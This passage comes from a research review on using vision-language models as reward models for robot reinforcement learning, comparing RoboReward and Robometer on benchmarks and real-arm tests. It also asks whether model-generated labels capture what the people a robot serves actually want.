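General-purpose models learn mostly from material other than robot attempts, so they score those attempts less reliably. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. The models scored the progress in each video from 1 to 5, and their scores were compared with correct scores that people had checked. No model did well across all the tasks.

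Collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the instruction to one the robot did not carry out, or by cutting the video off before the end. Two models they trained on 45,000 scored episodes came first and fourth on their benchmark, ahead of much larger models. In training on a real robot, rewards from the larger of the two gave better results than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse results than rewards from a person.

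In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) returned to comparisons, but between videos. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Given an instruction and two eight-frame videos, the model predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. It also estimates the progress at each frame of the first video, and this estimate later serves as the reward.

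The training pairs are of three types, none labelled by hand. Some show an expert's attempt and a failed attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. In the third type, one video runs forwards and the other runs partly or wholly in reverse, so that the robot seems to undo its work. A model that ignored the order of the frames could not reliably judge these reversed pairs, so training on them teaches the model to use the order of events, which single images don't show.

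Every video has eight frames however long the attempt took, because otherwise the model might learn to judge quality by length. The model therefore still can't distinguish a fast attempt from a slow one along the same path. The progress targets for expert recordings also rise evenly from 0 to 1 with time, which treats every second of a demonstration as equal progress toward the goal.

Liang and colleagues found that comparisons helped the model put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They scored the ordering on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 976 new recordings, the model scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were included too. The better RoboReward model scored 0.50. If there were no ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82 per cent of pairs were in the right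 order.

On a real robot arm, 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward's. RoboReward had often given top scores for picking up the wrong object. Robometer is trained on pairs with mismatched instructions, which should teach it to avoid this mistake, but they did not prevent the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues later found. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also reports poor results on one group of simulated tasks from both reward models it tested, one of which appears to be Robometer.

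*Beyond Pixels* (2026) also objects that scores from vision-language models are not smooth from one moment to the next, so an agent that learns from small differences between steps may follow the noise. It also says that large robot reward models need hours of further training for each task. The results on the real arm count against that as a general rule, since Robometer had no such training there. But on a separate set of recorded failures, further training raised Robometer's ordering score from 0.44 to about 0.80.

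### Whose idea of the task?

The evidence that a model can replace a person comes almost entirely from benchmarks with a known reward. Wang and colleagues, *VLM-AR3L*, Müller and Kudenko, and Katkuri and colleagues all measure success by the benchmark's definition, and none compares the model's choices with people's. *RoboReward* comes closest to such a comparison. It uses scores that people checked and includes a robot trained on human rewards, and the human rewards still produced better results.

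For a task such as opening a drawer, this may not matter much, because hardly anyone would dispute what the words mean. The contractors in 2017 were also applying criteria that somebody else had written, so a model that follows the same guide takes over the work of comparing clips without replacing the contractors' own preferences. The model can even avoid mistakes that a programmer makes in writing a reward. In the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, RL-VLM-F did better than labels from the benchmark's reward, probably because that reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

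The objection is stronger when the labeller is the person the robot is meant to serve. A one-sentence instruction leaves many choices open, such as whether a firm grip matters more than opening the door further, and the model settles them according to its training. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's biases may pass into the reward and then into the agent's behaviour. People also discover what they want by watching. Torne and colleagues' labellers did so with the wrinkles in folded shorts, which an instruction written at the start would probably not have mentioned.

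Keeping a person for the uncertain pairs only partly solves this. In PrefVLM and ROVED, a pair becomes a candidate for the person when the vision-language model's label and the reward model's prediction neither agree nor sharply conflict. But the reward model learns largely from the vision-language model's labels. If both models give high confidence to a choice the person would reject, the system keeps the label and doesn't send the pair to the person. Having the person also label a random sample of the confident pairs would show how often this happens, but neither study reports doing this.
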